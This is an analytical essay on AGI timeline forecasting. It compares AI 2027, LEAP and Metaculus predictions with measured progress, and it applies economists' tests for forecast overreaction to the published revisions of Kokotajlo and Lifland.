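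Forecasters had underestimated AI before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Across questions about three language-model benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

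### How AI 2027 could be slow and still beat most forecasts

*AI 2027* made dated predictions. In February 2026, co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of actual progress with each measurable prediction. They estimated that, overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation by October. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

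AI's speed-up of research was behind the scenario mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By their new estimate, reality was already behind in the first month, so most of the gap does not reflect a later slowdown in progress.

By August, Lifland and colleagues thought real progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the increase since February came from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of their worst misses. The February figure also depended on weighting each category of prediction equally, and averaging the individual predictions had already given 75%. Research speed-up was still well behind in August. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the group rated research speed-up as ahead of schedule.

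A pace below 1 means that progress was slower than in the scenario, but it could still have been faster than most people expected. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an event placed 12 months after publication arrives after 16 months, which is eight months early for someone who expected it after 24. *AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors expected, and most other forecasters expected even slower progress than the authors did.

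For example, in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about three work weeks, or 120 hours. LEAP's experts forecast 3.4 hours for the same date. The rough estimate for November is seven hours, which is about twice the experts' forecast and about 6% of the figure from the model run.

By 2026, even the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

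### Where progress did disappoint

Company leaders made the clearest overpredictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected agents to join the workforce that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Whether Altman was wrong also depends partly on what counts as joining the workforce, since Claude Code was already earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. Still, Karpathy was objecting to promises like these, and people who believed them had reason to be disappointed.

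Todd says AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, but that most forecasters expected none by now. The lack of such effects is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts failed. It is a better reason to question the value of high benchmark scores, though customers who pay over $100 billion a year for AI evidently find some use for it.

Models also remain weaker at work that a computer can't check. Kinniment and colleagues included such work in METR's November update. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which evaluation to build is close to a research lead's daily work, so this weakness matters more for AGI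 than falling a few points short on SWE-bench.

The writer Ramez Naam goes further and disputes that time horizons describe real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating METR's results gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of about 27 hours, while Naam puts the horizon for the companies' own work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but the METR-style figure is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

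Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length are impossible, no worker can complete 80% of them, so every worker's 80% horizon is zero. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, unless the staff handed over harder work as the models improved.

LEAP's panel was predicting METR's published figure, so none of this makes its forecasts too optimistic. It is a reason not to treat a model with a long time horizon as nearly AGI. METR explains that an eight-hour task in its tests is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, and that an experienced employee who knows the project might do it much faster. METR has also found that models' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

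### From a scored forecast to an AGI date

An AGI date combines an estimate of how fast AI is improving with an estimate of how far it has to go. Comparing benchmark forecasts with results tests only the first estimate. For example, two forecasters in January 2025 could both have expected AI to gain 15 points a year on some general scale, but predicted different AGI dates because they disagreed about how many points separated AI from AGI.

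| Points still needed for AGI | AGI date at 15 points a year | AGI date at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | January 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| 450 | January 2055 | January 2040 |

If progress turns out twice as fast, both forecasters should move their dates earlier, but they would still disagree by more than 12 years. The second forecaster resembles Ege Erdil, whom Epoch AI contrasts with Lifland. The two differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much one can infer about AGI from those scores. This is probably one reason why AI Digest's respondents with early and late dates scored so similarly when judged against a year of benchmark results.

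Fast progress can even raise estimates of how much progress AGI still requires. A system has now scored 94% on FrontierMath, but AGI has not arrived. Someone who thought in 2024 that such a system would have to be close to AGI might reasonably decide that the benchmark was easier or narrower than it had looked, and leave their forecast date unchanged.

The scored forecasts therefore test one part of the hype reading, whether people who forecast early AGI dates expected too much measurable progress. In early 2025, they did not expect much more than occurred, and they greatly underestimated revenue. They may still have been wrong about how much progress AGI requires, but these scores don't measure that.

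Being right about the near future is also weak evidence of being right about the distant one. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks over the rest of the century. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

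## Whether the path of the dates shows overreaction

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's date until AGI arrives, but economists have ways to judge forecasters before the outcome is known. They check whether one change in a forecast predicts the next, and whether people who keep changing their minds also become more certain. Applying these methods to AGI timelines first requires allowing for a movement in the dates that has nothing to do with mood or news.

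### How far a median drifts when nothing happens

Conservation of expected evidence binds probabilities, not the median dates that most forecasters publish.

Suppose in January 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any year, if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 6.6 years, so the median is July 2031. If 2025 passes without AGI, the wait is again 6.6 years and the median is July 2032. The median moves one year later every year until AGI arrives, even if the forecaster gets no bad news and makes no mistake.

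The same forecaster's probability for a fixed date obeys the rule. The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 starts at 52.2%. After a year, it is 100% if AGI has arrived, which has a 10% chance, and 46.9% if it has not. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 46.9% = 52.2%. Readers of AGI forecasts see only the case in which AGI has not arrived, so they see the small fall but not the large rise that balances it.

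How far the median drifts depends on the shape of the forecast. When a year passes without AGI, the forecaster removes that year's probability, q, and rescales the rest, which puts the new median at the old (50% + q/2) point. If each year around the old median holds a probability f, then

shift in years ≈ q ÷ (2f)

Here are four invented forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance for the coming year (q) | Chance for each year around the median (f) | Shift if the year passes without AGI |
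|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10% chance every year | 10% | about 5% | 12 months |
| Flat: 10% for each of eight years, 20% for later or never | 10% | 10% | 6 months |
| Peaked around the sixth year | 5% | 12% | 2.5 months |
| Either very soon or much later | 20% | 5% | 24 months |

Someone who thinks AGI will either come from current methods within a few years or take decades can lengthen their timeline by two years over one uneventful year.

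*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a puzzle, set for students, that has the same structure as the flat forecast. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in one of a desk's eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. Similarly, a forecaster can reasonably become less confident that AGI will arrive by 2032 and more confident that it will arrive next year.

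The earlier estimate of about a year of drift for Metaculus assumed that forecasters put a 10% probability on AGI arriving in 2025. If they put only 5% on it, drift accounts for six months. The median lengthened by 28 months from January 2025 to January 2026, so between a fifth and two-fifths of that change would have happened even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

Another way to remove the drift is to convert each median wait into the constant yearly chance that would produce it.

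| Forecast | Median wait | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 6.5 years | 10% |
| Metaculus, January 2026 | 7.8 years | 8.5% |
| Metaculus, mid-May to late October 2026 | 4.0 to 4.5 years | 14% to 16% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 4.5 years | 14% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | 2.5 years | 24% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 4.9 years | 13% |

The conversion is crude because nobody's forecast has exactly this shape, but it changes how the movements compare. On Metaculus, the loss of confidence in 2025 was much smaller than the gain in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 to January 2025, so his expected wait for AGI shrank by about two years. By January 2026 it was back to roughly what it had been three years earlier.

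### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that needs only a forecaster's past forecasts. If a forecast already contains everything the forecaster knows, its next change should be unrelated to its last one. The test fits

revision = a + b × previous revision + error

The constant a accounts for steady drift, and b measures how one revision carries over to the next. If a forecaster takes in news slowly, b is positive because part of this month's revision is left for next month, while b is negative if the forecaster overreacts and then corrects.

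The economists' overreaction formula, in which θ measures the excess response to the latest surprise, gives a value for b. Each revision consists of (1 + θ) times the new surprise minus θ times the previous one, so

b = −θ(1 + θ) ÷ ((1 + θ)² + θ²)

With the θ of 0.8 from the earlier invented run, b is −0.37.

Nordhaus found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, which means that these forecasters usually revised too slowly.

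The test can distinguish overreaction from slow updating but not from careless reporting, so a negative b would not prove that hype was at work. Suppose a forecaster always expects AGI in 2031 but reports 2030 one month and 2032 the next. Each error disappears at the next report, so revisions tend to alternate in direction, and b is −0.5 if the errors are random. Such errors do occur. Under the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, one forecaster described his own views, looked at his numbers again and corrected himself, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

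### Comparing revisions with later errors

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used outcomes as well. In their simplest model, a share λ (lambda) of forecasters learns nothing new in a given period and keeps its old forecast, while the rest are fully up to date. The average forecast then lags behind the news, and its error is predictable from its latest revision:

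outcome − average forecast = λ ÷ (1 − λ) × latest revision + unpredictable error

If λ is 0.5, the coefficient is 1, so an average forecast that has just risen by one point will still be one point too low, on average. American professional forecasters of inflation had a positive coefficient between 1969 and 2010, and its size implied that they updated every six to seven months. Overreaction would have made the coefficient negative.

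Economists disagree about how widely such results apply. Fuhrer found that individual professionals and consumers also underreact to new information, so the lag does not come only from averaging. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters' systematic errors do not stay the same, which makes it risky to apply a coefficient from one period to another. Coibion and Gorodnichenko themselves found that the lag shrank during recessions and almost vanished after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the news was impossible to miss.

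For AGI dates, the left side of the equation is unknown. Even after AGI arrives, the test will be weak, because every forecast in the series will be judged against the same outcome. Kokotajlo's moves towards later dates in 2025 will all look mistaken if AGI comes in 2027, and too small if it comes in 2036. We would learn little from either result about how he generally responds to news.

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve sooner than AGI forecasts. The closest to a usable case is AI Digest's question on FrontierMath, which some people answered before the o3 announcement and others after it. On that one benchmark, the median rose by about 16 points and was then about 4 points too high, which gives a coefficient of −0.25, or mild overreaction.

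### Changing one's mind without becoming more certain

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who learns something should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For any rational forecaster,

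expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

A person whose forecast swings back and forth without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably overreacting. The earlier series of invented forecasts, for the chance of AGI by the end of 2032, shows how the calculation works.

| Change in the forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 58% | 0.0324 | 0.2436 |
| 58% to 50% | 0.0064 | 0.2500 |
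| 50% to 44.6% | 0.0029 | 0.2471 |
| 44.6% to 47% | 0.0006 | 0.2491 |
| Total | 0.0423 | up from 0.2400 |

This forecaster moved by 0.042 and became slightly less certain. But the rational forecaster who received the same news went from 40% to 50% and then to 47%. That is a movement of 0.011, and this forecaster ended equally uncertain. Both moved more than their uncertainty fell. The equation holds on average over many forecasts, but any single path can violate it by chance.

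The method also can't show overreaction from a list of dates without probabilities, because it relies on the fixed scale of probabilities, from 0% to 100%, and dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational person. An estimate could bounce between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times and still be rational if there was always a tiny chance that the true value was in the billions. Their proof concerns expected values, but medians have the same problem when a forecast has a tail stretching past 2100.

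Metaculus's published quartiles can be roughly converted into probabilities. The crowd's chance of AGI by July 2031 was 50% in January 2025, about 56% in February, about 38% in January 2026 and about 54% in the later 2026 reading. The squared changes add up to about 0.06. A rational crowd that starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the question is settled. This crowd reached about a quarter of that in roughly the first year and a half of a six-and-a-half-year wait, which is not unusual. More frequent readings would add some movement, but they would have to add a great deal for the crowd to look irrational.

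The spread of the crowd's dates is also consistent with rational updating. It widened when the dates moved later and narrowed when they moved earlier. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should fall in an average year but may rise if timelines lengthen, because the probability spreads over more years.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after very brief fluctuations were removed. In the overreaction formula, the excess is 2θ + 2θ², so 20% corresponds to a θ of about 0.09. The run with a θ of 0.8 assumes far stronger overreaction, with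 movement almost four times what it should be. If AGI forecasters resemble the geopolitical ones, overreaction can explain only a small part of why their timelines lengthened in 2025.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Much of the news in 2025 was weak evidence. METR could barely tell whether GPT-5 was on trend, and its developer trial had 16 participants. The finding gives some reason to suspect that forecasters overreacted to such results, but it can't show that they did, because it comes from people judging other things.

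### The revisions of Kokotajlo and Lifland

Only the authors of *AI 2027* have published enough dated medians to try Nordhaus's test on. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by +1, +1.5, +0.5, +0.45 and −1.5 years. Setting the constant to zero, because there are so few numbers, gives

b = (1 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 1.5) ÷ (1² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.5

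Subtracting one month of drift for every month that passed lowers b to about 0.4, which is still positive, whereas overreaction would make it negative. But with only four pairs of revisions, the typical error of b is about 0.5, so an efficient forecaster could easily have produced the same numbers.

Lifland's median moved by −1, +2, +2, −0.5 and −1.5 years from December 2024 to April 2026, which gives a b of 0.2. The half-year step comes only from reading November's "2035" as mid-2035, when January's forecast was for January 2035. Leaving out the January reading changes b to −0.2. Because the sign of b depends on how one date is read, b is not evidence for or against overreaction.

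Counting the directions of the changes instead of their sizes in years gives slightly more evidence. Since 2018 Kokotajlo's AGI date has moved earlier four times in a row, then later four times, and then earlier in April, August and, judging by the group's joint statement, November 2026. Of the ten changes after the first, eight went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were a coin toss, eight or more would match about 5% of the time. Without the dates for 2018 and early 2020, which the group partly guessed, the count is six out of eight, and the chance of at least that many matches is 14%.

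If these runs are more than luck, the most likely cause is slow updating. Someone who overreacted to o3 and then corrected the mistake should move their forecast later once and stop, or even move it slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his later four times over eleven months. He may have been unwilling to change a well-known forecast by several years at once, or he may have waited for colleagues to reach the same view.

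A series of similar findings can also produce a run, but only if each was partly a surprise. If the slow progress he saw by August made more slow progress likely in November, the August date should already have allowed for it. The group tries to allow for good news in advance. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August 2026 forecast, a reply under the post by Lifland and colleagues said it had not, because their forecasting model already assumes a stronger AI every few months.

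Runs can be rational when the event that would break them is rare and large. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day without one and would collapse if he made one. Similarly, someone waiting for a breakthrough in AI moves their forecast a little later with every quiet month.

The change of direction in April 2026 does not help to choose among the three readings. Forecasters would have changed direction if they had been too gloomy, or if they had seen strong new evidence such as Claude Opus 4.6. Random movements also change direction sooner or later, and it is not unusual for a fifth move to go against the previous four.

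### How many revisions a test would need

The typical error of b is roughly 1 ÷ √n for n pairs of revisions. This determines how many pairs are needed before overreaction of a given strength would usually put b two typical errors below zero.

| θ | Expected b | Pairs of revisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.37 | about 30 |
| 0.3 | −0.22 | about 80 |
| 0.09, as among geopolitical forecasters | −0.08 | almost 600 |

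Kokotajlo had four pairs. If he keeps revising his forecast about four times a year, as he has recently, detecting even the strongest overreaction in the table would take until the early 2030s. Augenblick and Rabin's test would be no quicker. Based on simulations, they recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. The Metaculus crowd's swing produced about 0.06, so reaching 3 would take about fifty independent swings of that size.

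Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they respond to the same events and to one another. If k series have an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six series with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, but it is surely high among the best-known forecasters. Kokotajlo, for example, took account of Greenblatt's views in both August 2025 and August 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was near. Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates for fully automated coding were about two years apart in January 2026 and still about two years apart in August, because both had moved by nearly the same amount.

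Metaculus's daily medians could provide hundreds of revisions, but most of these come from a handful of people entering forecasts, so they would mainly measure turnover among forecasters. The slow movement out to 2033 and back would still be one rise and one fall.

Some of the revisions came from work on the group's models rather than from news. Excluding those parts of Lifland's July and November steps removes most of his lengthening and nearly all of the evidence for the test. A group that repairs a model bit by bit may also move its forecast several times in one direction, which looks like a slow reaction to events. The authors' decision in August 2026 to assume no deliberate slowdown may likewise have extended the run of shortening without any news about AI.

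### Whether 2026 is another peak

The shortening in 2026 was too large to be only a recovery from excessive pessimism. On the constant-chance conversion, the Metaculus crowd's forecast fell from 10% a year in January 2025 to 8.5% in January 2026, then rose to about 15%. Even if the fall to 8.5% was entirely a mistake, undoing it accounts for only 1.5 of the 6.5 points gained afterward. There was plenty of good news that could explain the rest.

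Defenders of the hype reading can answer that 2026 is a new peak, that the excitement of early 2025 has returned in a stronger form, and that the dates will lengthen again when it passes. Some features of the November forecast fit this view. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their largest single reason was one report on one company. In August, Lifland had written that his old date of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the original model's December 2028, but less than three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

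Scored predictions count against overreaction. Forecasters at a peak of hype should expect too much progress in the following months, but they expected too little for 2026. Todd recalls that critics accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype, yet its benchmark predictions for the end of 2026 proved too low. LEAP's experts underestimated the growth of time horizons in spring 2026, when forecast AGI dates had already been moving earlier for months. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's equation, slow updaters raise their expectations but still predict too little. Forecasters may still be too slow to update about benchmarks and too hasty in judging what benchmarks imply for AGI, and no test of forecast revisions can rule that out.

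Questions that resolve soon would test for overreaction better than another year of AGI dates. Meeting Augenblick and Rabin's threshold would take about twelve questions that start at 50% and are followed until they resolve, since each begins with an uncertainty of 0.25. Forecasters would have to record their probabilities repeatedly until each question resolved. The questions would also have to be about different things, because twelve questions about METR's next measurement would count as little more than one.

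A new lengthening of timelines in 2028 would not show that November 2026 was a peak. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 75% chance before 2032. If 2027 ends without AGI, the half of the probability that fell before 2028 is ruled out, and the median moves from the end of 2027 to the end of 2031. Journalists would probably call this four-year lengthening another reversal, even though the original forecast implied a 50% chance of it.
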